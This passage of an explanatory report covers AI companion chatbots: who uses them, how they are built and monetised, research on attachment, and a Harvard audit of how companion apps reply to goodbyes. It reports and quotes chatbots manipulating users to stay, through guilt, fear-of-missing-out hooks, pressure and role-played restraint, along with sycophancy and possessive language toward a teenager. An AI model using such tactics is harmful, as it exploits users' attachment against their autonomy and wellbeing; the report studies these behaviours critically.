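# Emotional manipulation by AI companion chatbots, and the ethics of ending chatbot relationships abruptly

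## What are AI companions, and who uses them?

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone talks to as a friend, partner or confidant, for an ongoing personal relationship rather than to get a task done. Some companies design and market chatbots for this purpose, but many people also use general assistants designed for tasks such as homework and office work. The user writes or speaks, the software answers as a particular character, and over months the exchange can come to matter a great deal to the user. The company that owns the software sets the price, decides how the character may behave, and can change or close the service. This combination of user attachment and company control is the starting point for arguments about emotional manipulation by companions and about what happens to users when a companion changes or disappears.

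Replika, made by Luka, gives each user a single companion to name and shape. Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz offer catalogues of characters that users write and publish for anyone to chat with. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general assistants. Their makers did not design them as companions and say such use is rare, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, but people still form relationships with them.

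Even a small share of general-purpose chatbot users can be a lot of people. Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, found that 44 percent of American adults use ChatGPT and 3 percent use Character.AI. If one in ten ChatGPT users treated it as a companion, they would outnumber all the adults on Character.AI. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) examined 110 companion platforms but concluded that general-purpose tools dominate this kind of relationship. A product's branding is also a poor guide to how people use it. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 202 people, interviewed 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, and found people drafting text with Replika and confiding in ChatGPT.

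Denise, an invented user, is 46, divorced, and works nights on a hospital switchboard. Fourteen months ago she downloaded a companion app (also invented) and set up a persona called Callum. A persona is the name, character and manner that a chatbot presents. She pays $70 a year and talks with Callum on most of her breaks. She knows that Callum is software. Her sister knows about the app, but her colleagues don't.

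### What a companion consists of

To Denise, Callum is one thing. The app produces Callum out of several parts, and a single message shows how they fit together.

Suppose Denise types, at three in the morning, that her shift has been rough and her sister still hasn't rung. A typical app builds a much longer text around her message and sends that to the language model. The text begins with the persona instructions, most of which Denise never sees (Callum is dry and kind, comes from Aberdeen, asks about her day and doesn't lecture), along with the company's rules about forbidden subjects. Next come some memories. The model retains nothing about Denise between conversations, so the app keeps notes in a database, such as her sister's name and the row at Easter, and copies in whichever ones look relevant. Her recent messages follow, ending with the new one.

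The language model then continues this text with a reply in Callum's manner. The model is a program trained on an enormous quantity of writing to predict what comes next. Separate filters check what users send and what the model produces, and may block the reply or replace it with a stock message. The interface then shows the words beside Callum's face or reads them out in Callum's voice.

A change to any of these parts can change Callum. If the company loses the database, Callum keeps the same voice and jokes but has no record of the sister. If the company adds a line to the instructions telling every persona to avoid romance, Callum stops using an endearment that Denise has heard for a year. A stricter filter can have the same effect without any change to the instructions. For some users, a new voice in the interface may be enough to make the companion seem different.

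Replacing the model is the least visible change and perhaps the most thorough, because a different model will follow the same instructions differently, for example with shorter sentences or fewer questions. After its founders left, Character.AI switched from its own models to open ones from Meta, DeepSeek and others, according to the research firm Sacra. A character's written description could stay exactly the same through that switch. The two best-known disruptions came from different parts of the product. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) recounts that Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, and that OpenAI's August 2025 move to a new model, GPT-5, reportedly made ChatGPT colder.

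In *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43, and analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum about AI partners. Participants found changes by the company, such as retired models and new safety restrictions, more disruptive than public opinion or the views of their own social circles. Some wrote detailed behavioural instructions to keep a persona consistent, and some moved it to another company's chatbot. The participants were committed enough to join such communities, so their distress is weak evidence about the average user. Their workarounds show how little of a companion the user controls. Denise could paste Callum's description and her old chats into another chatbot, but she could not move the model itself.

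### How the products earn money

Most companion companies are private and publish little about their finances. MiniMax, the Chinese AI company behind Talkie, had to disclose more when it applied to list its shares in Hong Kong. In the first nine months of 2025, Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, brought in $18.75 million. Advertising made up $11.2 million of that, subscriptions $6.6 million, and in-app purchases, such as credits for virtual items, about $1 million. The two apps averaged 20 million active users a month. Only 1.39 million people paid anything during the period, and they spent about $5 each.

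MiniMax makes money from the typical Talkie user through advertisements. It records that revenue when a user views or clicks on an ad, so it earns more when users spend longer in the app.

Subscriptions work differently. MiniMax charges upfront and gives no refunds. Denise likewise pays the same $70 whether she opens her app nightly or forgets about it, and her company risks losing only next year's $70. Time spent in the app matters mainly because someone who has lost interest has little reason to renew. It matters more directly where the basic chat is free. Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue* contrasts Replika, which it classes as a subscription business, with Character.AI, which offers free chat and sells its heaviest users an upgrade at $9.99 a month. People buy the upgrade when they reach the limits of the free version, which only people who chat a lot do.

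Long conversations also cost companies money, because every reply takes computing power. Running its models accounted for more than 90 percent of MiniMax's cost of sales. A subscriber who talks for hours every night may therefore be unprofitable, and the most profitable subscriber never cancels and doesn't talk too much. Across these business models, companies have a firmer motive to prevent cancellations than to lengthen conversations, though the motive to lengthen them is strongest where advertisers pay. The American Institute for Boys and Men (2025), a research group, describes the core design goal of companion products as attachment rather than efficiency. The accounts help explain why a company might choose that goal, but they don't show what any company actually did.

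The maker of a general assistant has different incentives, because most of its customers came for something other than companionship. Lee and colleagues point out that emotional connection in these products competes with broader product aims and safety constraints. The company can make a change that its companion users hate but most of its customers hardly notice.

### Some terms

In psychology, attachment is a bond in which a person seeks closeness to another for comfort and security and is distressed by separation. Heavy use alone isn't attachment. An accountant who gets angry during a ChatGPT outage because a spreadsheet is due is upset about losing a tool. Denise, who turns to Callum after a bad call and sleeps poorly when the app is down, shows something closer to attachment.

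A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a figure who cannot return it, such as a viewer's feeling that a television presenter is a friend. The term fits Callum imperfectly because Callum, unlike the presenter, always replies, and uses the sister's name correctly. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, calls this kind of bond "pseudosocial". Some nights Denise worries about Callum's feelings, though nothing about how the app works requires Callum to have any.

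That worry is also a case of anthropomorphism, which Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, define as attributing human-like properties, such as emotions or intentions, to things that are not human. They distinguish it from anthropomorphic design, the deliberate addition of human cues like a name, a face or first-person speech. Denise is anthropomorphizing, while the company that gave Callum a sigh was using anthropomorphic design. People need very little encouragement to anthropomorphize. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, credited it with understanding and empathy, and researchers still call this tendency the ELIZA effect. It may persist even when people know they are talking to a computer.

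Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. If Denise drafts a furious message to her sister and asks whether to send it, a sycophantic chatbot praises her honesty, but it would have praised her generosity if she had drafted an apology. Lee and colleagues note that OpenAI described its own model GPT-4o as "overly flattering or agreeable". Alex Cardinell, the chief executive of the companion app Nomi, told Axios that sycophancy remains the hardest problem in companion AI.

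A dark pattern is a design that steers users toward choices that benefit the company but go against the users' own wishes or interests. The term predates AI companions and also covers shopping sites. Denise's app would be using a dark pattern if it offered renewal on a bright button and hid cancellation three menus down in grey type.

### How many people use them, and how many feel a bond

The most widely repeated figure in 2026 was 27 percent, which Newsday reported as the share of Americans who turn to chatbots with personal, emotional or social queries. Newsday mentioned that this category included entertainment. Boles, writing for Harvard's news service, left out entertainment and described the figure as a measure of relationship advice, romantic chats and social connection.

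The 27 percent figure comes from Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions*, a May 2026 survey. It counts adult internet users as "AI companion users" if they had used a chatbot in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including companionship when lonely, romantic chat and amusing oneself. The figure therefore includes people who used a chatbot only for amusement.

Rainie and Husser (2026) published the detailed results under the same title, and these allow a better estimate. The polling firm YouGov screened about 4,000 adults and gave the full questionnaire to the 1,000 who qualified, so nearly every percentage in the survey is a share of those 1,000. Multiplying those percentages by 0.27 gives a rough share of all American adults online.

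| Answer | Share of "companion users" | Rough share of adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI for entertainment | 66% | 18% |
| Used AI when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Used AI for romantic chat | 9% | 2% |
| Feel emotionally connected to at least one AI tool | 36% | 10% |
| Would miss it a lot if they could no longer discuss personal matters with AI | 24% | 6% |
| Describe AI as somewhat like a friend or confidante | 17% | 5% |

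The finding that 5 percent used AI when lonely is consistent with independent survey data from Pew. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half used chatbots at all. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) breaks down use by purpose and reports that 10 percent used them for emotional support or advice and 4 percent for companionship.

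Much larger figures also circulate, but they tend to come from looser questions or narrower groups. Pillay (2026) reports that, in data from 70 countries, two-thirds of regular AI users go to AI at least monthly for emotional support and advice on sensitive personal issues. The 31 percent figure in Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) also comes from regular AI users, and only a small minority used companion apps. Autonomy (2025), a British research organisation, found that four in five people aged 18 to 24 in the UK had interacted with an AI companion, and that roughly half of those did so regularly. Young people do use AI companions more. A 2025 survey by the charity Common Sense Media, cited by the American Institute for Boys and Men, found that just over half of American teenagers use them at least a few times a month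 and 13 percent use them daily.

Far more people have tried a chatbot companion than feel attached to one. Walter Pasquarelli, an independent researcher, surveyed people in the US and the UK. Axios reports that he found nearly 80 percent of those aged 18 to 34 had some experience of chatbots for companionship, but fewer than 10 percent of those aged 25 to 34 felt a bond, and no other age group scored higher. Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot*, a survey of 1,000 American adults in November 2025, found that 6.4 percent had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with one. The survey's margin of error is 3.2 points, so the 10 percent in the table is just outside its range, and that 10 percent includes people who agreed only somewhat. A fair estimate for the United States is between one adult in twenty and one in ten, which would be more than ten million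 people, more than "almost no one" suggests.

Even that range depends on how the pollster asks. Rainie and Husser asked the same 1,000 people about AI and friendship in three ways in the same week. When the alternatives were "just a tool" and "mostly a tool", 17 percent called AI something like a friend. When asked directly whether AI was a friend, 31 percent said yes, and 42 percent agreed that their interactions were "a kind of friendship".

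About 38 percent of respondents agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI, but that figure may well include people who use it as a work tool, like the accountant with the spreadsheet. Agreement rises steeply with use, from 13 percent among people who open a chatbot a few times a year to 58 percent among daily users. A single survey cannot show whether daily use creates the bond or results from it.

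## How do companion products create attachment?

Most explanations begin with attachment theory, which the British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed to explain the tie between infants and their caregivers. In Bowlby's account, a child keeps track of whether a protective figure is within reach. When the child is frightened, ill or tired, or the figure disappears, the child feels less secure and seeks comfort. Once comforted, the child goes back to exploring. Researchers later applied the theory to adult couples and to people's bonds with pets.

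Researchers look for four signs of attachment. Denise turns to Callum, her companion chatbot, after a bad call, which makes Callum a safe haven. She sleeps poorly when the app is down, which is separation distress. If she kept Callum close through the day, that would be proximity maintenance. Callum would be a secure base if knowing that comfort was available made her readier to do difficult things, such as ringing her sister.

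Julian De Freitas, who studies AI and consumer psychology at Harvard Business School, argues that companion users show all four features of attachment, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. One study he draws on followed 14 Replika users who had worked the chatbot into their lunch breaks and bedtimes. In another, Replika users rated their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member, while users of a general assistant ranked it below the people in their lives. These findings are about closeness and don't show whether anyone used Replika as a secure base.

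Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads*, think researchers use the word "attachment" far too freely. They write mainly about robots, but their criteria also apply to chatbots. Fondness and sadness at parting count as attachment only if the person also uses the partner as a safe haven and a secure base. The bond must also be to that partner in particular, which researchers can only check by offering an alternative. They can't infer it from time spent together, since infants don't reliably attach to whoever does most of the feeding and changing. By this standard, Denise would have to prefer Callum to another chatbot that was just as kind. Khan and Blagrove agree with an earlier review that no current human-robot relationship qualifies. Most studies of companions use a questionnaire to measure one or two of the signs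 of attachment, and "attachment" in their results usually refers only to those signs.

### A trial that varied the chatbot

An experiment that randomly assigns people to different chatbots can separate the product's effects from what users bring to it, which surveys of people who already have companions can't do. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with 2,028 British adults, recruited to match the population by age, gender and race. Each person talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

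All the participants used the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, but the researchers had altered how strongly its replies encouraged a relationship. They found a direction in the model's internal activity, which they call a steering vector, that corresponds to joking, expressing emotion, claiming lived experiences, confiding in the user and showing an interest in them. Adding the vector makes the model warmer, and subtracting it makes the model cold and formal. The settings ran from −1 to +1, with 0 leaving the model as Meta released it. The researchers preferred this to written instructions because users can persuade a chatbot to ignore its instructions.

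The comparison below is between the warm settings and the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| The chatbot was engaging | +7.4 |
| The chatbot was likeable | +5.4 |
| The chatbot was helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 |
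| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

Liking and attachment peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5 and were lower at +1, where the chatbot's displays of emotion may have struck people as false. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become steadily more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model matched a setting of about +0.3, so ordinary assistants were not far below the level that produced the strongest bonds.

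The effects also changed over the month. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people can keep wanting a thing they enjoy less and less. In the first session, participants rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the warm chatbots and risen for the cold ones. Yet sadness at the end of the week increased over the same period, and faster with warmer chatbots. About 23 percent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more would follow this pattern.

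Four weeks of conversations with a warm chatbot had no discernible effect on people's emotional health, loneliness or social connection, although they felt slightly better right after a conversation.

The finding about wanting is less certain. It rests on one question about sadness, and most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Their attachment could have been deepening, or the question may no longer have felt hypothetical. For a measure that didn't depend on self-report, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them an unpaid chance to say goodbye. A surprising 44 percent did, but people with warm chatbots were no more likely to do so overall than people with cold ones.

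The comparison also probably overstates the effect of warmth, because the cold chatbots were colder than anything a company would normally sell. The steering vector turned all the relationship-seeking behaviours up or down together, so the trial is better evidence for their combined effect than for the effect of any one of them.

### The features one at a time

Attachment theory explains constant availability more easily than any other feature. Callum answers at three in the morning, when Denise is tired and alone and her sister is asleep. People look for comfort at such times, and whoever reliably provides it is well placed to become a safe haven. A chatbot also can't get fed up with her, and *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that users needn't worry about annoying a companion by talking to it too often. In *What My AI Boyfriend Taught Me*, Marigold and Logel (2026) describe Nate,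 an AI boyfriend that Denise Marigold, a relationship researcher, created on Replika. Nate replied the moment she wanted to chat, and both researchers admitted to being charmed.

Users say much the same. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the most popular posts on a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, and about 12 percent mentioned constant support as a benefit. These posts come from enthusiasts, though, and round-the-clock access can't be essential to attachment, because Kirk and colleagues' participants had only a few minutes each weekday and many were still sad to stop.

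The case that personalised, validating replies create attachment is stronger. When Denise says that her shift was rough, Callum picks up on the word "rough" and asks what happened. People tend to feel close to someone who seems to understand them, and in the trial, warmth increased feeling understood more than any other sign of attachment.

Validation overlaps with sycophancy, and this evidence doesn't separate the two. In separate tests, Kirk and colleagues set the steering vector somewhat beyond the range they used with participants, and the model's sycophancy score rose from 37 percent at the coldest setting to 89 percent at the warmest. People with a warm chatbot were therefore probably also talking to a more sycophantic one. Denise may like Callum for being kind to her or for agreeing with her about her sister, and she may not know which.

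Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, believe that a chatbot's memory speeds up attachment, and they want regulators to limit it in emotional conversations. But when Kirk and colleagues gave half of their participants a chatbot with notes on previous conversations, it made almost no difference. Those participants noticed the memory and saw the chatbot as slightly more of a friend, by 3 points, but found it no more likeable or engaging. Warm chatbots gave people some impression of being remembered even when the chatbots had no memory.

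Memory may do more to sustain a bond than to start one, so a month may be too short to show its effect. Denise has fourteen months of shared jokes with Callum, and losing them would hurt more than losing two weeks of small talk. About 13 percent of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied discussed memory and continuity, and one described distress after a glitch erased a deep conversation.

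People usually become close through mutual self-disclosure. One person admits something small, the other responds in kind, and both go a little further next time. A chatbot has nothing to confide, so companion products have to invent things for it to disclose. Scientific American describes companions that come with family backgrounds, and others that claim to have anxiety or depression. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to increase a chatbot's warmth, including how much it confided, but warmth made people only 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal thoughts. Average comfort was already 68 out of 100 across all versions of the chatbot. The assigned topic mattered more, so people may need permission to open up more than they need a chatbot that confides first. People told to discuss their emotions and personal lives ended the month 9 points more comfortable than people told to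 discuss government policy.

Some products also send messages without waiting for the user. A reporter for the NZ Herald paid US$19.99 a month for an AI boyfriend called Bob, which then sent selfies, kept a diary of their dates and messaged constantly. Unlike a reply, an unprompted message gives the impression that someone was thinking about the user while they were away. It also brings the user back to the app. Both effects could plausibly create attachment, but one reporter's two weeks with Bob are only anecdotal evidence.

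Avatars and voices encourage users to anthropomorphize a companion, and they strengthen what researchers call social presence, the feeling of being in the company of someone who responds. Some companies charge extra for more control over a companion's looks or voice, which suggests they think users value these features. Users' reactions to losing a familiar voice are the clearest sign that voice matters. In the Reddit posts about model updates, roughly one discussion in eleven concerned a changed voice, and one user complained that the companion with the new voice seemed to have no idea what their relationship was. These complaints show that a voice can become part of a companion someone already loves, but they are weaker evidence that the voice made them love it.

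Replika lets users choose a relationship status but charges for some, such as partner or spouse. A label like "husband" might encourage someone to act like a wife, and people tend to value what they have paid for. The forum gives some reason to doubt that the label has much effect. ChatGPT sells no such status, yet posts mentioned it more than twenty times as often as Replika, and members had married their chatbots anyway, some with real rings.

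### When the user looks after the chatbot

Attachment is half of the tie between a child and a parent, and the other half is caregiving, the parent's urge to protect someone who seems to need it. De Freitas's more original argument is that companions trigger both. A companion comforts Denise, but it also behaves as though it had feelings and a life of its own, so she starts to feel responsible for it. Attachment explains why she opens the app after a bad call, while caregiving would explain why she also opens it on a good evening, when she'd rather watch television, because Callum mentioned yesterday that the evenings are long.

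Users who want comfort can stop once they feel better, but users who see the companion as a dependant have to worry about what happens to it when they leave. De Freitas connects this worry to the guilt-inducing replies that some companion apps give when users say goodbye.

Some users worry about what would happen to their chatbot without them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a post from a Replika user who called the chatbot "a program" but still agonised over what would become of it if the user could no longer log in. The user couldn't put the question aside and had stopped talking to the chatbot for a day. On the forum that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied, someone torn between a boyfriend and a chatbot called Cipher thought leaving would break Cipher's heart.

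It is harder to show whether the chatbots' expressions of need cause these feelings. Kirk and colleagues found indirect evidence. After a month, people with warm chatbots scored 11 points higher on how conscious AI seemed to them, and about 5 points higher on belief that it really was conscious or had feelings. A single conversation didn't shift that belief. Someone who thinks a chatbot can suffer has more reason to look after it, but the researchers didn't test whether participants felt a duty to do so.

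When a chatbot expresses jealousy, it asks the user to protect the relationship from other people. General assistants can produce this kind of possessive language too, not only companion apps. Shi and colleagues cite US Senate testimony by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In the messages they quote, the chatbot presented itself as knowing him more fully than his brother did. A case like this doesn't establish how often general assistants produce such language or what effect the language has by itself.

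### Tracing traits to their causes

Knox and colleagues look for the causes of such behaviour. They list eighteen potentially harmful traits and analyse four in detail: relationships with no natural end, vulnerability to the company withdrawing the product, high attachment anxiety, and a tendency to make users protective. For each trait, they identify possible causes and possible harms.

*Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) describes attachment anxiety in people as a strong fear of rejection together with a craving for closeness. A companion can act the same way without feeling anything. Suppose Callum keeps asking whether Denise is getting bored. The framework's list of causes suggests several explanations. The model may have learned the habit from novels full of insecure lovers. The company may have tuned the model to keep people talking, and acting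 insecure worked. Or a writer may have thought that a little neediness made Callum more believable. Identifying the cause helps the company choose the right fix, because filtering the training data won't help if the problem comes from tuning the model for engagement.

Another cause on the list is giving users what they want in the moment and ignoring what they want on reflection. Knox and colleagues compare this to handing a cigarette to someone trying to quit. Denise might enjoy Callum's jealousy and still wish she saw more of her friends.

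The possible harms include lost autonomy, worse relationships with other people, and deception. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is speculative. They collected traits from reported incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, and kept the ones they judged plausibly harmful. Some of the proposed causes are documented. For example, the makers of the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce explicitly optimised it for engagement. But Knox and colleagues didn't measure any of the causal links they propose, so these still need to be tested in experiments.

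Its definition of harm makes those experiments difficult. A companion harms someone only if they end up worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. So a researcher couldn't establish harm just by showing that Denise feels guilty about Callum. They would have to compare her with someone whose Callum never asked for reassurance, which would require a version of Kirk and colleagues' dial that controls only neediness.

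Benchmarks address the easier question of whether models show such traits at all. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) used language models to help write 368 test messages based on Reddit users' accounts of AI companionship, and sent them to four general-purpose models. Another model graded the replies. The four models all encouraged companionship, for instance by flattering the user or expressing human-like emotions, more often than they set boundaries. Of the encouraging replies, those that set the chatbot above other people were the rarest. Results for vulnerable users were mixed, with Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemma 3 setting few boundaries and OpenAI's o3-mini and Microsoft's Phi-4 setting more. The paper nonetheless concludes that models set fewer boundaries just when users are most vulnerable. Newer models have since replaced all four tested models.

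Each INTIMA test consists of one message and one reply, as does each of the 100 tests in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025), which cover over-attachment, manipulative engagement, social isolation and other risks. Because attachment takes longer than one message to form, extended conversations are a better way to study it. *CompanionBench* (2026) uses them, in Chinese and English, and tries to distinguish real support from a performance of warmth. A supportive companion sometimes has to challenge the user or hold back from offering a solution. Models built for role-play were the most immersive but scored near the bottom. If that result holds up, the products that seem most like a partner may be among the worst at giving a partner's support. None of these benchmarks measures whether a person becomes attached.

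### Design or user?

Another explanation is that lonely or anxious people arrive ready to attach to something, and companions don't create much of the attachment themselves. Some research supports this. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) cites research by Xie and Pentina in which distressed people with little human company became attached to chatbots that seemed to offer support and security. In *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active users on how attachment style and age shape the intimacy they form with companions in response to loneliness. Of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed, six connected their AI relationship to past trauma, and eight mentioned without prompting that they were neurodivergent.

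But the people in these studies already had companions or had become attached to chatbots. The studies can show that these users differ from one another, and perhaps from everyone else, but not what would have happened if the same people had used a blander chatbot.

Random assignment avoids this problem because it spreads lonely and anxious people about evenly across the warm and cold chatbots. The differences in Kirk and colleagues' table are therefore effects of design. They are also fairly small. Warmth added 6 points to people's sadness at the end of the week, when the average across all versions was in the forties. Most of that sadness would have been there with a cold chatbot too. It could reflect the participants' personalities, the habit of a daily conversation, or how people fill in scales. The trial shows that design matters in a general population, but not how much more it might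 matter for someone like Denise, who went looking for company.

The topic of conversation mattered at least as much as the chatbot's style. Discussing personal matters increased reliance by 8.6 points, three times the effect of warmth. Shi and colleagues report a similar pattern in a study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Nobody had told the chatbot to act as a companion, and the participants had not sought one. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for taking personal problems to a human fell by 10.3 percent and the preference for AI rose by 11.6 percent. People who could talk about anything shifted in the same direction, though their preference for humans fell only about half as much. Preferences hardly changed among people assigned impersonal topics.

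Shi and colleagues think that most emotional reliance on AI begins with practical use. Someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions how angry they are with a colleague, gets a kind reply, and comes back the next time they're upset. Shi and colleagues base this view partly on the Reddit forum. Of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed there, 10.2 percent described falling into an AI relationship by accident, most often after using the chatbot for work or other practical tasks, and 6.5 percent described seeking one out.

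The remaining posts, more than four in five, didn't say how the relationship began, and the ones that did may be unreliable. Pataranutaporn and colleagues noticed that members follow a kind of script when they introduce their partners, saying that they weren't lonely, weren't looking, and let the relationship grow by itself. People who expect strangers to call them desperate have good reason to tell it that way. The OpenAI study is better evidence because researchers chose the topics and asked about preferences before and after, but it measured stated preferences, not whom people went on to confide in.

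## What do companion apps do when a user says goodbye?

When Denise's break ends, she types that she has to get back to the switchboard, as she might tell a friend on the phone. She could just close the app, but saying goodbye signals that she is leaving while she is still there to read a reply.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, is the main source of evidence on manipulative farewells, which are emotionally loaded replies to a goodbye that push the user to stay. It reports how often people say goodbye to chatbots, an audit of six apps, and three experiments with about 3,500 American adults.

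### How often people say goodbye

The researchers searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, such as "goodbye", "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23.2 percent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a general chatbot. The rate was 11.5 percent in 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a companion app for wellbeing, and 11.8 percent in 2,198 conversations from an earlier study of loneliness, in which people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day.

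Across all three chatbots, users said goodbye in about 13 percent of conversations. De Freitas and colleagues later write that nearly a quarter of companion users say goodbye, but that figure comes only from Cleverbot, the least companion-like of the three.

Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and more than half of the longest ones included one. The researchers take this to mean that engaged users are more likely to say goodbye. Some of the rise may come from the method, since a longer conversation has more places where a farewell expression can appear, including goodbyes from people who then stayed. The pattern still makes sense, because someone who has been chatting for an hour has more reason to feel that leaving without a goodbye would be rude.

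In the Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025), De Freitas describes a goodbye as a voluntary signal that the user is about to leave, and says the makers of an app that earns money from engagement will be tempted to act on it.

### What six apps replied

The researchers audited PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, using GPT-4o to play the user. GPT-4o started a casual conversation, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then sent a goodbye from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers recorded the companion's reply and began again with a new account or a fresh conversation, until they had 200 replies from each app.

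Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The examples below come from the study, except the last, which is invented. FOMO stands for fear of missing out.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect: leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
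| Pressure to respond: the user owes an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| FOMO hook: the user will miss something | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Restraint: the user can't go without permission | The chatbot grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Denise says her break is over, and Callum asks what she had for lunch | 3% |

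The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59 percent of goodbyes, Talkie to 57 percent, Replika to 31 percent, Character.AI to 26.5 percent, Chai to 13.5 percent and Flourish to none.

The five apps other than Flourish produced 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000, which gives the study's main figure of 37.4 percent. With Flourish included, the rate is 374 out of 1,200, or 31.2 percent. Some press reports, including Tangermann's *Harvard Research Finds That AI Is Emotionally Manipulating You*, gave 43 percent. That number comes from the working paper's abstract, but it doesn't match the results, since 43 percent of 1,200 would be 516 replies. It may be left over from an earlier draft. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), the abstract for a talk De Freitas gave that April, gives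 the rate as "over one-third".

The 2025 abstract also calls the 1,200 farewells real. The companions' replies were real, but the people saying goodbye were not.

Both averages give each app equal weight, regardless of how many people use it, so neither describes what a typical user would see. Someone who says goodbye every night would get a manipulative reply about four nights a week on PolyBuzz and one on Chai.

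The premature exit category is also broad. It includes lines like "You're leaving already?", which friends say to be nice, and the researchers didn't measure how often people say such things to each other. Readers who think that line is harmless will find all the rates too high, though the audit also found 50 replies in which the chatbot restrained the user.

Advertising doesn't explain the differences between apps very well. PolyBuzz and Talkie, which showed ads at the time, had the highest rates. But Chai also showed ads, and it had the lowest rate of the five. Replika had no ads, and its rate was more than twice Chai's.

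Some of the manipulative replies may reflect how the characters were written. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, many of them written by users. A character written as jealous will respond jealously to a goodbye, and grabbing someone's arm is normal in role-play. But this can't explain all the manipulative replies, because Replika has no such catalogue of characters, and nearly a third of its replies were manipulative.

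The researchers had predicted that Flourish would behave differently. It focuses on mental health, and its maker is a public benefit corporation, a type of business with a stated social purpose. The audit found no manipulative responses to goodbyes from Flourish, which shows that a companion app can let people leave. With only one such app in the audit, it's impossible to say which of Flourish's differences explains the result.

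### How people reacted

The first experiment tested whether these replies keep people talking. In May 2025, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. A pop-up then told them the required time was over and had them send one of three ready-made goodbyes. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or a line using one of the first five tactics in the table. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or carry on for up to ten minutes.

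| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Further seconds | Further words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| FOMO hook | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 |

All five tactics clearly beat the neutral farewell on every measure. De Freitas and colleagues say in summary that manipulative farewells increased engagement by up to 14 times, a number the press repeated widely.

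The figure of 14 applies only to the number of messages people sent after FOMO hooks. They sent an average of 3.60 messages after a hook and 0.23 after a neutral farewell. That is almost 16 times as many, or an increase of between 14 and 15 times the neutral figure. The same calculation gives an increase of five times for seconds and six times for words. These multiples are large mainly because people did so little after a neutral farewell. An average of 0.23 messages means that at least three-quarters of them sent nothing more. The hook added an average of between three and four messages and about 82 seconds.

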